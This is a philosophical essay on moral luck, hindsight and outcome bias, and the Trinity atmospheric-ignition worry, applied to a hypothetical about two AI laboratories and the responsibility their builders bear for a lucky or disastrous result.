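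Williams argues that no moral rule could approve Gauguin's choice in advance. A rule that great artists may neglect their families is useless to someone who cannot yet tell whether he is a great artist. A rule that excused anyone convinced of his own greatness would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. Williams also questions a rule that requires the conviction to be reasonable, asking whether Gauguin is supposed to consult professors of art.

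The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges Gauguin's choice by whether, when he made it, he had good reason to think that he had talent, that his family would hold him back, and that the South Seas would help. If he had never painted anything and merely felt that he had greatness in him, his choice was irrational whatever he went on to paint. A good outcome does not show that a choice was justified, though people often defend their choices by pointing to how they turned out.

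Williams accepts something like this for most decisions. An investor who chooses carefully and loses money regrets the loss but would use the same method next time. Gauguin's choice is not one of a series of similar decisions. If he succeeds, he looks back from the standpoint of his life as a painter, so his deepest regret cannot be that he chose that life. Williams adds that high stakes alone do not make a decision like Gauguin's, because the result must also shape what the person later finds important. This explains why a successful Gauguin would feel vindicated, but not yet why anyone else should agree with him.

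### Failures inside and outside the project

Gauguin's project can fail in two ways. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from ever painting again, his family has suffered for nothing and he has no justification for leaving, but he will never learn whether he was wrong to go. Williams calls this extrinsic failure, because the cause lies outside the project. If Gauguin reaches Tahiti, paints for years and proves to have no gift, the failure is intrinsic, and he learns that he was wrong to go.

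A gamble can also succeed because of what someone else does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which Gauguin's paintings are mediocre but an eccentric critic finds a way to make them meaningful to people. It suggests that we might then be unable to tell whether Gauguin's choice was justified.

An intrinsic failure can be partly caused by someone other than the person who gambled. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and the relationship collapses because it has to carry too much weight. Williams counts this failure as intrinsic, although Vronsky is part of the cause. The failure would also have been intrinsic if Vronsky had killed himself. If he had died in an accident, Anna's project would have ended without turning out to be a mistake.

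*Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams* questions whether the intrinsic cases involve luck at all. It argues that a failure from within a project is not just bad luck, and that only luck from outside the project can relieve people of responsibility. On this view, Gauguin could use an injury as an excuse for failing, but not his lack of talent.

### What success would give Gauguin

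Lang sets out six readings of Gauguin's supposed justification and finds problems with all of them. The simplest reading is that great paintings outweigh the harm to his family. On that reading, it would make no difference how he failed, since an injured painter and an untalented one both leave the world without great paintings. It also wouldn't cover Anna, whose happiness would have given the world nothing comparable. Another reading is that Gauguin is justified because he fulfils himself. Lang replies with a second Gauguin, who only wants to spend his days painting and does not mind painting badly. This man can fulfil himself without succeeding, so he does not need to wait and see how his work turns out.

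On other readings, Gauguin is justified because he does not regret leaving his family once he has succeeded. Lang objects that Gauguin could not know beforehand that success would keep him from regretting it, and that if he felt sure it would, he had probably already stopped caring about them. Being justified does not normally prevent regret anyway. Williams's blameless lorry driver had every right to be driving and still feels terrible.

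Not regretting a decision is also little evidence that it was right. Lang cites the philosopher R. J. Wallace's discussion of a girl who has a baby at fourteen. If she and her child get on well, she will be unable to regret the decision when she is older, but it may still have been wrong at the time.

Lang's most refined reading is that success changes Gauguin's whole outlook. His aim and what he did to achieve it now seem acceptable to him, though he can still remember why they troubled him. Lang then imagines a third Gauguin, who paints for years with little to show for it and gradually comes to feel that the attempt was worthwhile. His outlook has changed too, but if that were enough to justify him, justification would come too easily. A defender of ordinary morality can say that none of these Gauguins has escaped its demands and that they have only stopped caring about them. The same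 doubt applies to an AI founder who looks back on a successful gamble with a clear conscience.

In a postscript published in 1993, Williams questioned whether it matters if a reaction counts as moral. He could not see how it would comfort someone whom everybody shuns and despises to hear that other people's feelings toward them were not moral. Lang thinks this makes the original essay more puzzling, because if the label is unimportant, Gauguin gains little by escaping specifically moral criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the postscript suggests a way to keep the control principle by accepting that morality is less central to our lives than we thought. On that view, the unlucky builders might deserve no moral blame for the disaster and still be shunned for it.

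### A laboratory founded on a bet

Suppose the founders of both laboratories expected somebody to build transformative AI soon regardless, and believed the world would be safer with a careful company among the leaders. Some real builders have given much the same reason for starting. Like Gauguin, the founders stake a great deal on what they cannot yet know about themselves, namely whether they can make such systems safe and will stay careful under competition.

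Williams's objections to a rule that would justify Gauguin in advance partly apply to AI companies. A rule that careful companies may build dangerous systems would not help founders who cannot tell whether their company will be careful, and a rule for companies convinced of their own carefulness would permit nearly all of them. But it isn't absurd to require that the conviction be reasonable. Outsiders can test a laboratory's safety methods on weaker systems and check whether its leaders have kept earlier promises. They could not prove that the bet is sound, but the founders have far more evidence to consult than Gauguin had, and less excuse for letting the outcome decide whether they were justified.

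Only the decision to found a laboratory resembles Gauguin's. After that, the laboratory trains and releases one system after another, and people can judge these repeated decisions by how well they were made. Engineers who discover after a release that they skipped an important test have reason to be alarmed at what they did, even if nothing went wrong.

The founders' bet fails intrinsically if the laboratory lacks what they were betting on. Its safety methods might not work on the systems it builds. Or the methods might work, but the laboratory's success might attract money and rivals and speed up the race the founders meant to calm. Much of that second failure would occur in other companies, as part of Anna Karenina's occurred in Vronsky, but it would still refute the founders' reason for starting.

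If a war destroyed the laboratory's data centres, the founders' failure would be extrinsic. It would also be extrinsic if a disaster at a rival ended the whole industry, provided that the disaster would have happened even without the founders' laboratory. But if the rival had cut its testing short to catch up with the careful laboratory, the disaster would count against the founders' bet.

The disaster at the unlucky laboratory is harder to classify. Its safety methods missed the flaw, which looks like an intrinsic failure. But the lucky laboratory used the same methods, and they would have missed the same flaw if its random starting numbers had produced one. If the disaster shows that the methods were inadequate, they were inadequate at both laboratories. In that case, the lucky builders resemble the mediocre painter with the helpful critic, and their success does not justify their gamble.

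Williams could answer that drawing the random numbers is part of training a system, so the luck is intrinsic and only the lucky founders gain a basis for thinking they were justified. He does allow intrinsic luck to lie outside the person. But unlike Gauguin's paintings, which show whether he could paint, the draw shows nothing about the founders.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Success does not oblige Gauguin's family to forgive him. Williams says that Gauguin has no right to have them accept his justification if he succeeds, and will have none to offer if he fails. Similarly, he thinks that when a politician injures some people for a good result, those people may properly refuse the justification even though the rest of us may properly accept it. It would be patronising to tell them that they are too closely involved to see the whole picture.

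Another of Williams's examples fits AI builders better than Gauguin does. A trustee who looks after children's money may not gamble with it, even if the children would receive all the winnings and he could reasonably take the same gamble with his own savings. Winning does not weaken the objection. Many of the patients cured by the lucky laboratory's system were among the people it might have killed, and they can be grateful for the cure while still objecting that nobody asked them before taking the risk.

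The founders might reply that they never accepted a trustee's duties, and that the people they put at risk came to no harm, unlike Gauguin's family. The first reply is weak, because the founders have no more right to gamble with strangers' lives than a trustee has to gamble with a child's savings. The second does distinguish a laboratory whose gamble succeeds from Gauguin, but children whose trustee gambles with their savings and wins are also unharmed, and they still have a complaint against the trustee.

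The founders' gamble also affects far more people than Gauguin's, billions of strangers rather than a few people he knows. Williams's argument from a changed outlook does not address this difference. Building AI may well give a founder's life its meaning, and success may make it impossible for that founder to wish that things had gone otherwise. But nobody else has to judge the gamble from the founder's point of view. The argument may explain why successful founders will think well of themselves, but it gives the people they endangered no reason to agree.

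Ordinary software engineers take smaller gambles of this kind. In *Moral luck and computer ethics*, Horner (2010) complained that writers on the ethics of computing had unjustly neglected moral luck. He thinks that because people can adapt computers to almost any purpose, systems become steadily more complex, unreliable and uncertain. As they spread into new settings, chance plays a larger part in what they do. Horner thinks moral luck matters most for professional responsibility, where someone has to work out who is responsible for what. He adds that moral theories differ in how vulnerable they are to luck, so how a case is resolved will depend on the theory one starts from. A theory that judges actions by their consequences will treat the two laboratories differently from one that judges by duty. But people who disagree about blame may still agree on what someone should do after causing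 a disaster.

### Taking responsibility without deserving more blame

Williams's lorry driver feels agent-regret although he did nothing wrong. Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, changes the example to two drivers who are both slightly at fault. Each has put off having his brakes checked, which makes an accident 10 percent more likely. A child runs in front of one of them and dies. That driver has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and feels that he must do something for the family. The other driver gets home safely and reads about the accident the next morning. He books a brake check at once and never neglects his brakes again, but he has no nightmares and drives to work as usual.

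Wolf thinks that the two drivers deserve equal blame, but she does not want them to feel the same. We would be appalled if the driver who killed the child reacted like the lucky driver, and we would worry about the lucky driver's mental health if he had the nightmares. But the unlucky driver's friends would be right to tell him that he was no worse than many others. So it seems that he ought to feel worse about himself even though nobody else ought to think worse of him.

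Wolf argues that good people have an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for more of what they cause than a fair observer would assign to them. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase they broke even when it is unclear whose fault it was. The head of an agency may similarly take the blame for harm that the agency's practices caused. Wolf compares the virtue to generosity, but she thinks it also shows that people accept that they affect each other by accident as well as on purpose. This is why we expect the person who broke the vase to offer to pay, and are slightly puzzled when a bystander does. People can also take too much responsibility, and Wolf doubts that all Germans ought to feel responsible for the consequences of the Third Reich.

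According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore hold that once we accept greater self-blame for greater harm, we have no good reason to deny moral luck. *Wrongdoing by Results* (Gardner 2012) reconstructs Moore's own argument for moral luck. People feel guiltier when they have caused harm than when they have been just as careless and caused none, and Moore's explanation is that they are in fact guiltier.

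Gardner agrees with Moore that results matter morally, but he finds Moore's argument for this circular. Moore infers that a person is guiltier from the fact that they feel guiltier. This works only if the extra guilt is appropriate, and it is appropriate only if the person really is guiltier. Feelings can also be mistaken. Gardner, who grew up in Glasgow in the 1970s, says he might feel a flicker of unease at seeing two men embrace, although he believes there is nothing wrong with it.

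Wolf thinks real feelings are too mixed to divide neatly into guilt that matches a person's fault and agent-regret that matches the harm. She suggests that no principle fixes exactly how much guilt a given fault calls for, so the harm can properly influence how much people blame themselves. She thereby concedes more to Moore than she would by accepting the neat division, but this does not commit her to saying that the driver deserves more blame.

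*Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* goes further and treats agent-regret as a kind of guilt. One of its cases is a real driver whose memoir, *Half a Life* (2010), describes an accident and its toll on him. If people often feel guilty without believing they did anything wrong, guilt is poor evidence of blameworthiness, and Moore's argument is much weaker.

Darren Domsky has a different objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses his work to illustrate the criticism that Wolf describes only part of what people do. People want the driver who killed to blame himself more, but they also judge him to be more blameworthy, and Wolf needs to explain that too. Domsky is not defending moral luck. In *Tossing the Rotten Thing Out* (2005), he maintains that he has solved the problem by attributing our intuitions about it to a selfish bias. *Doors, keys, and moral luck* (2005) replies that a selfish bias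 should have produced the opposite intuition, and that only a philosophical argument could settle the matter. Domsky's objection to Wolf seems right, since she says more about what the driver should feel than about why others condemn him, but it gives the driver no reason to do less for the family.

### Answering for harm without fault

Wolf describes what a good person would offer, and the philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks that victims can demand some of it as a right. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), he presents a "Lorry Driver Paradox", three claims about Williams's case that are each plausible but cannot all be true. He resolves it by arguing that people can be morally answerable for harm without having been at fault. People are answerable in this sense when others can properly ask them to give reasons for what they did, including what good they saw in it.

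Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. The lorry driver is answerable because everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. He therefore owes the child's family an answer if they ask for one, even if they already know that he was careful. The answer can be as short as saying that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Unlike strict liability in law, answerability lets him escape blame by showing that he took proper care.

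The argument for this starts from an idea of Gardner's. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but does not manage it, the reason still applies, and he should take them tomorrow or make it up to them in some other way. Kiener argues that the driver likewise has to do the next best thing once his precautions have failed, and that answering the family is part of that. If he treated the death as nothing to do with him, he would show them disrespect and add to the harm.

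The comparison is imperfect, because the father left something undone while the driver did everything his duty required. Kiener says the driver's precautions still failed to achieve their purpose. He offers the theory as the best explanation of such cases, and admits that this is not a conclusive argument. David Shoemaker, who thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, denies that the driver is answerable. On Shoemaker's view, the driver might still talk to the parents out of decency, but they could not demand it on the ground that he is answerable. Kiener's view is more attractive here, because it is hard to believe that parents who asked the driver to talk to them would be asking for a favour.

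Many people contribute to what an AI system does. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the tyres' poor grip happen to coincide. Kiener holds that Carol, Dan and any testers, designers and regulators who contributed to the crash are each answerable for all of it.

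Many philosophers worry that AI creates "responsibility gaps", in which nobody is responsible for the harm it does. Kiener thinks that it creates too many responsible people. Nobody could question thousands of them, and it would be unfair to pick out a few, but some could volunteer. David Enoch argued that people can make themselves responsible simply by declaring that they are, and critics objected that responsibility cannot appear from nowhere. Kiener can reply that the volunteers were already answerable, and that volunteering allows others to question them without injustice. Kiener (2025) develops the theory at greater length in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, drawing partly on how states waive their immunity in international law.

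### What builders would owe the survivors

Suppose the unlucky laboratory's system kills millions of people before somebody shuts it down, but the original gamble was justified, so nobody is to blame. An engineer who wrote part of the training code could still expect to feel agent-regret. That does not mean thousands of employees should ruin their lives. Williams recognised that people can punish themselves irrationally, and that sometimes there is nothing useful left for them to do.

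Wolf's virtue would require the most from the laboratory's leaders. They should offer help and money before an inquiry has determined anyone's share of the blame, and take responsibility for what their staff did instead of pointing to the team that ran the final tests. It would require much less from a junior tester. Wolf also relies on friends and onlookers to tell the unlucky driver that he is judging himself too harshly. After a disaster on this scale, most onlookers would be grieving, and few could console the builders.

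If Kiener is right, the survivors could also demand answers. The builders would have to explain what precautions they took, what the tests found and why they went ahead at 10 percent, which in practice would mean opening their records. They would also have to explain what good they saw in the project to people whose relatives it killed, and those people would be entitled to reject the explanation. Kiener leaves open whether such questioning will lead to blame. The builders at the unlucky laboratory would owe the survivors an answer even though an inquiry there would not find, as one at a real laboratory might, that a manager had suppressed a warning.

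The builders at the lucky laboratory killed nobody and would not have to answer for the deaths. But they would have just learned that methods identical to theirs can miss a lethal flaw. Wolf's lucky driver had his brakes checked as soon as he read the news. If the builders trained their next system without first looking for such a flaw, they would be taking a risk that they now had reason to think was larger than they had assumed, and they could no longer say that they had been only as careless as their counterparts.

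## How knowing the result changes people's judgments

Anyone who judges the builders at the two laboratories after the disaster will already know which system killed people. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how such knowledge affects people's judgments. Their experiments help explain why people tend to blame the unlucky more, and parts of the explanation make that tendency look like a mistake. But the experiments cannot show how much blame the builders deserve.

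In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read accounts of unfamiliar events. One account, described in LessWrong's *Hindsight bias*, was of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas that could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the background. Fischhoff also told each of four other groups that a different one of these results had occurred. Everyone then said how likely they would have thought each result beforehand. People who were told a result gave it a higher probability than people who knew only the background, an effect called hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty felt before an event, and count more than 800 papers on it.

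Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated a version of it with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60. (d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Seda and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same version with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of d = 0.12. A database entry for Fischhoff's paper, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a second failed replication, from 2024, but its wording is so close to the Brazilian study's that the two may share data.

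The effect also depends on what experimenters ask. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning of them, but remembered their own predictions as closer to what happened than they had been. So we cannot assume that an AI disaster would look inevitable afterwards just because a Gurkha victory did in another experiment. Experiments in which people judge someone's decision are a better guide to how they would judge AI developers.

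### The same decision with two endings

Outcome bias is rating a decision as better or worse because of its result, when the result adds no relevant information about the decision. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five studies with undergraduates, who read about medical decisions and gambles with money and their results (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988). The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. When the result was good, they still thought better of the decision-maker's reasoning or competence, or were more willing to let that person decide for them.

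The first of these studies had only 20 participants. Each rated 15 medical cases, and some gave the same decision the same rating twice because they remembered their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, therefore gave each of 692 people one case with one ending. In the case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. But 8 percent of patients die from the operation, which is close to the risk the two laboratories took. Some participants read that the patient decided to go ahead, and others read that his physician did.

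On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the decision averaged 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Participants had to answer a question about the 8 percent risk correctly before continuing, so they did not have to infer the risk from the result. Even the 44 people who said that the result should not count rated the decision higher after a success, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96. But participants as a whole leaned clearly towards thinking that it should count, so many of them were judging consistently with their own view. Whether they were mistaken depends on whether results should count when judging decisions. Nothing in the story suggested that the patient was a poor candidate for surgery, though a failed operation might be a sign of that.

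The gap was larger for the physician, who was risking someone else's life. People rated the physician and the patient about equally after a success, but after a failure the physician averaged 0.45 and the patient 0.90. When participants explained their ratings, 29 raised ethical concerns about the physician whose operation failed and only 16 about the one whose operation succeeded, although both had done the same thing. AI builders are in the physician's position, so we might expect many critics to object to the lack of consent only after something goes wrong. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group that wasn't told the result, so we cannot tell whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

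### From a bad result to blame

Someone can think a decision was poor without blaming anybody for it. In 2008 the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that results strongly affect how much blame and punishment people assign, but barely affect whether they call an act wrong or impermissible. He proposed that people judge wrongness mainly by what someone believed and wanted, but also consider what the person caused when they assign blame and punishment. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, confirmed that punishment depends heavily on results, but found that blame is closer to wrongness in how little results affect it. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because Cushman's questions used the word "blame" and theirs used "blameworthy". Kneer and Machery mention unpublished findings that results affect answers about "blame" more than answers about "blameworthy".

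Their main scenario resembles Nagel's baby in the bath. A mother leaves her two-year-old son standing beside the bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version, the mother, Anna, returns to find her son drowned; in the other, Beth returns to find hers safe. Among 196 people who each read one version, those who read about Anna judged her more blameworthy than others judged Beth (d = 0.39) and much more deserving of punishment (d = 0.79). Of another 95 people who read both versions, 87 percent rated the two mothers equally blameworthy and 89 percent rated their acts equally wrong, but only 64 percent thought they deserved the same punishment. In a second scenario, in which a toymaker does not test his paint for lead, the corresponding figures were similar, at 83, 89 and 55 percent.

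Most of these participants did not blame the unlucky person more when they compared the two cases directly, although philosophers have often assumed that people do. To find out why people who read only one story do judge by the result, Kneer and Machery asked 566 other people further questions about the bath. Those who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59 percent on average, against 47 percent for Beth. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely, but they did not judge her to have been more aware of the danger.

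This suggests that a bad result makes harm seem more probable, which makes the person seem more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. In the toymaker scenario, the result had no significant effect on blame once Kneer and Machery controlled for perceived probability and negligence. However, participants gave their moral verdicts before estimating any probabilities, so they may have raised their estimates to justify those verdicts.

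Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, asked participants about probability first and, more importantly, tried to change their probability judgments directly. They ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants, using two scenarios. In one, a farmer houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. She believes it will not flood this year and spends the money for flood barriers on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. Either the river stays low, or an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. In the other scenario, a man tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection, and either meets nobody or hits another car and injures its driver.

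The table shows how strongly the result affected judgments of blame and punishment, measured by d.

| What participants saw | Flood: blame | Flood: punishment | Intersection: blame | Intersection: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| One ending, after first estimating the risk | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Two possible endings, one of them marked as real | 0.48 | 0.44 | not significant | 0.91 |
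| One ending and an expert's figure for the risk | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| Both cases side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 | below 0.28 | 0.74 |

In the flood scenario, the expert told a court there had been a 5 percent chance of a flood. Participants then thought a flood had been about equally likely whether or not one happened, and the outcome's effect on blame fell by nearly half. It fell by about a quarter in the intersection scenario. This is better evidence for the chain than the statistical analysis, because the experimenters changed the perceived probability and blame changed with it. More than half of the participants still put the chance of a flood above 5 percent, so Kneer and Skoczeń think a more prominent figure might have worked better. But a small effect on blame remained in both scenarios, so some people seem to hold a bad result directly against the person who caused it.

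When participants saw the cases side by side, more than 60 percent rated the two farmers equally blameworthy and 86 percent did so for the two drivers, so any difference left in the average ratings came from a minority. Only about half thought the lucky and unlucky person deserved the same punishment. People apparently think punishment should depend partly on results, and Kneer and Skoczeń do not regard that as a bias in itself.

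Knowing the risk does not always help this much. Everyone who rated the heart operation knew about the 8 percent risk, and the result still had a large effect on their ratings. This may be partly because they were rating a decision rather than a person's blameworthiness.

### When a result is evidence

Some philosophers had already suggested that results matter only as evidence of what someone knew and how careful they were. Kneer and Machery trace the idea to Norvin Richards, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Brian Rosebury, among others. We cannot see knowledge or care directly, so we infer them partly from what happened. On this view, a judge who knew all the facts would blame two people equally if they had known the same things and been equally careful.

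Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, argues that good intentions are not enough, because people also have a duty to find out what their actions are likely to do. The duty is stricter when more is at stake, and it requires people to allow for their own vested interests. They may stop investigating when acting now would do more good than further inquiry. Rosebury thinks that someone who sincerely believed Stalin was a benefactor of humanity can still be culpable for not investigating more carefully. A builder who sincerely believed that a dangerous system was safe could be culpable for the same reason.

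On this view, the parent in Nagel's example is equally negligent whether or not the baby drowns. If the baby drowns, the parent's horror and self-reproach intensify each other until the parent can hardly tell them apart. Rosebury thinks a reflective observer can separate the guilt from the bad luck, and most of the people who compared Anna and Beth did separate them.

Treating a disaster as evidence of carelessness is often reasonable. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful and have a 1 percent chance of disaster, while the other half are careless and have a 20 percent chance. If all we know about a laboratory is that it caused a disaster, the probability that it was careless rises from 50 percent to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 percent. But if we then read its records and establish that it was careful, the disaster is no further evidence about its care. The same is true of the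 two laboratories, because we know they took the same precautions.

This makes it harder to show that the participants were biased. Kneer and Skoczeń infer a bias from the fact that most of the effect disappears when people see both cases. But someone who reads only that a farm flooded has some reason to think that floods were fairly likely there. Someone who reads about two identical farms, one of which flooded, has the same evidence about both and should assign them the same risk. A perfectly rational reader could therefore respond differently when shown one case than when shown both.

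A better sign of bias is that readers who learned of the flood thought the farmer had had less reason to expect a dry year, although the story said that nobody foresaw the downpour. Kneer and Machery add that even if an accident is good evidence that the risk was high, it does not show that the person should have known this at the time, and negligence depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen.

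Even a complete explanation of why people blame the unlucky more would not prove them wrong, since a biased judgment can still be correct. Kneer and Machery argue that there is no real puzzle of moral luck because so few people blame Anna more than Beth when they see both cases, but those few could be right. Comparing cases may also distort judgments, since people who see two matched stories are inclined to give matching answers. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* describes an experiment in which people blamed a father more if his belief that his son would stay out of the bath turned out to be false, even when the boy came to no harm. It concludes that science can show how we judge people but not whether we should hold them responsible for luck.

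The experiments weaken arguments that rely on the reaction itself. Suppose someone's only reason for thinking that a drunk driver who kills is more blameworthy than one who doesn't is that it seems obvious. That reason is weaker because most people stop making this kind of distinction when they compare similar cases, and misjudged probabilities may explain much of the distinction. Hartman's argument from luck in opportunity does not start from that reaction, so the experiments don't weaken it.

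### Judging a disaster or a success

In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of earthquake experts to six years in prison for manslaughter because they had not warned the public about an earthquake that killed 300 people. Bernstein and colleagues suggest in *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) that the court, knowing what had happened, decided that the group should have known more than it did. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. If the scientists had made unfounded claims to residents, they would have been at fault whether or not an earthquake followed.

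An inquiry into an AI disaster could make the same mistake. It would probably find that somebody had given a warning, and in hindsight that warning would stand out from the others. To decide whether ignoring it was careless, the inquiry would need to know what evidence supported the warning at the time and how many equally serious warnings had not been followed by a disaster.

Telling the members of an inquiry to ignore the result may not be enough. A chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reports that people could not overcome hindsight bias even after experimenters explained it and encouraged them to compensate for it. But in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew a result lowered their estimate of its probability from 59 to 49 percent when they were asked to judge as if they didn't know it.

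Kneer and Skoczeń's results suggest giving people something more specific to think about. A panel judging the unlucky laboratory could also read the lucky laboratory's records and look for any decision that differed. A real inquiry would not have an identical laboratory for comparison, but its members could write out in detail how the same decisions might have ended well.

An expert's figure for the risk would be harder to provide because, as Kneer and Skoczeń point out, experts can give one only when the probability can be estimated at least roughly in advance. River records make this possible for floods, but informed people disagree widely about the risks of transformative AI. A single figure could also mislead an inquiry, because it would strongly influence judgments and depend on which expert the inquiry asked. It would be better to report the full range of informed people's estimates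 from before the disaster, including the builders' own. Dated documents are the best source for these, since people's memories of what they expected tend to shift towards what happened.

The inquiry should also avoid excusing the builders too easily. They would have an interest in calling the disaster unforeseeable. If Rosebury is right, they are responsible for what they should have found out as well as for what they knew. Skipping a test without good reason counts against them even if the test would not have caught the flaw.

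People celebrating an AI success have less reason to look for faults. Aiyer and colleagues found that participants held the decision-maker more responsible for a successful operation than for a failed one, averaging 6.0 and 5.5 out of 7. After a success, they were also more inclined to think that most people would have made the same choice. Anyone who wants to honour the builders for their judgment, not only their results, should therefore ask for the same records an inquiry would demand, including any objections that managers overruled. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) similarly advises staff who review cases to consider what was known at the time, and to check that people are not repeating a decision only because it worked before in a different situation.

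After a success, the builders themselves may come to believe that their system was always likely to work, and may take less care with the next one. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that people who underestimate how much an event has taught them become overconfident, and that seeing no surprises in the past can lead to many in the future.

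## The Trinity test and what a good result proves

On 16 July 1945, scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, some of them had asked whether such a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and kill everyone on Earth. The air did not burn, but a careless group would have got the same result, so to judge whether these physicists were careful we have to look at what they calculated and whom they told.

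### Whether the air could burn

In a 1991 interview, reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, described how the question arose. In 1942 a few physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight of them, including Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. One day Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found it "incredibly unlikely" that the air would ignite.

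An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller worried about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide extremely fast, which requires extremely hot air. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the heated air loses it. The heated air loses energy mostly through X-rays given off by its electrons. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they carry the energy away instead of heating the air nearby.

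In an article for the public, Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at that higher temperature, the sun would need several million years to use up its carbon, which is far too slow for an explosion. The sun stays hot because its radiation escapes very slowly, whereas a small hot region in the sea would lose its heat almost at once.

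The fullest analysis is a classified report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, a year after the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain its method in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men estimated this from the size of the nuclei. They compared the energy that fusion would produce at each temperature with the energy that radiation would remove, and found that the loss was always greater. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It shrank as the temperature rose, but no bomb then under consideration could produce the temperatures at which it became uncomfortably small. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching those temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres.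 Even then, hot electrons would lose further energy to light and stop the reaction.

The report left open a distant possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than those it covered. It also described further work as highly desirable, because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Other physicists did that work. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, repeated the calculation on computers in 1975. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, equal in energy to 375 million tons of TNT. Although the simulation greatly exaggerated how easily nuclei in the air react, the reactions died out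 after adding less than 2.5 percent to the explosion's energy. A simulated sea with over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses relatively easily, added only 0.006 percent.

### Compton's three in a million

Oppenheimer took his news by train to Compton, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan, and the two men talked beside the water. Wiescher and Langanke date the meeting to the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's account. Compton recalled in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that they had concluded they needed further experiments to be sure the atmosphere would not ignite.

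Many later accounts add that Compton set a limit on the risk. The only source for this is "The bomb – the end of the world?", a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. She also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery "than to run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Someone who meant that might have wanted a stricter limit than three in a million.

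No known calculation gives such a figure. Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the 1946 report contains no estimate of the probability and no basis for deriving one. He still thinks Compton probably said what Buck reported, because Compton apparently never corrected her, and a man accused of gambling with humanity's future would have wanted to. When Kent asked about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

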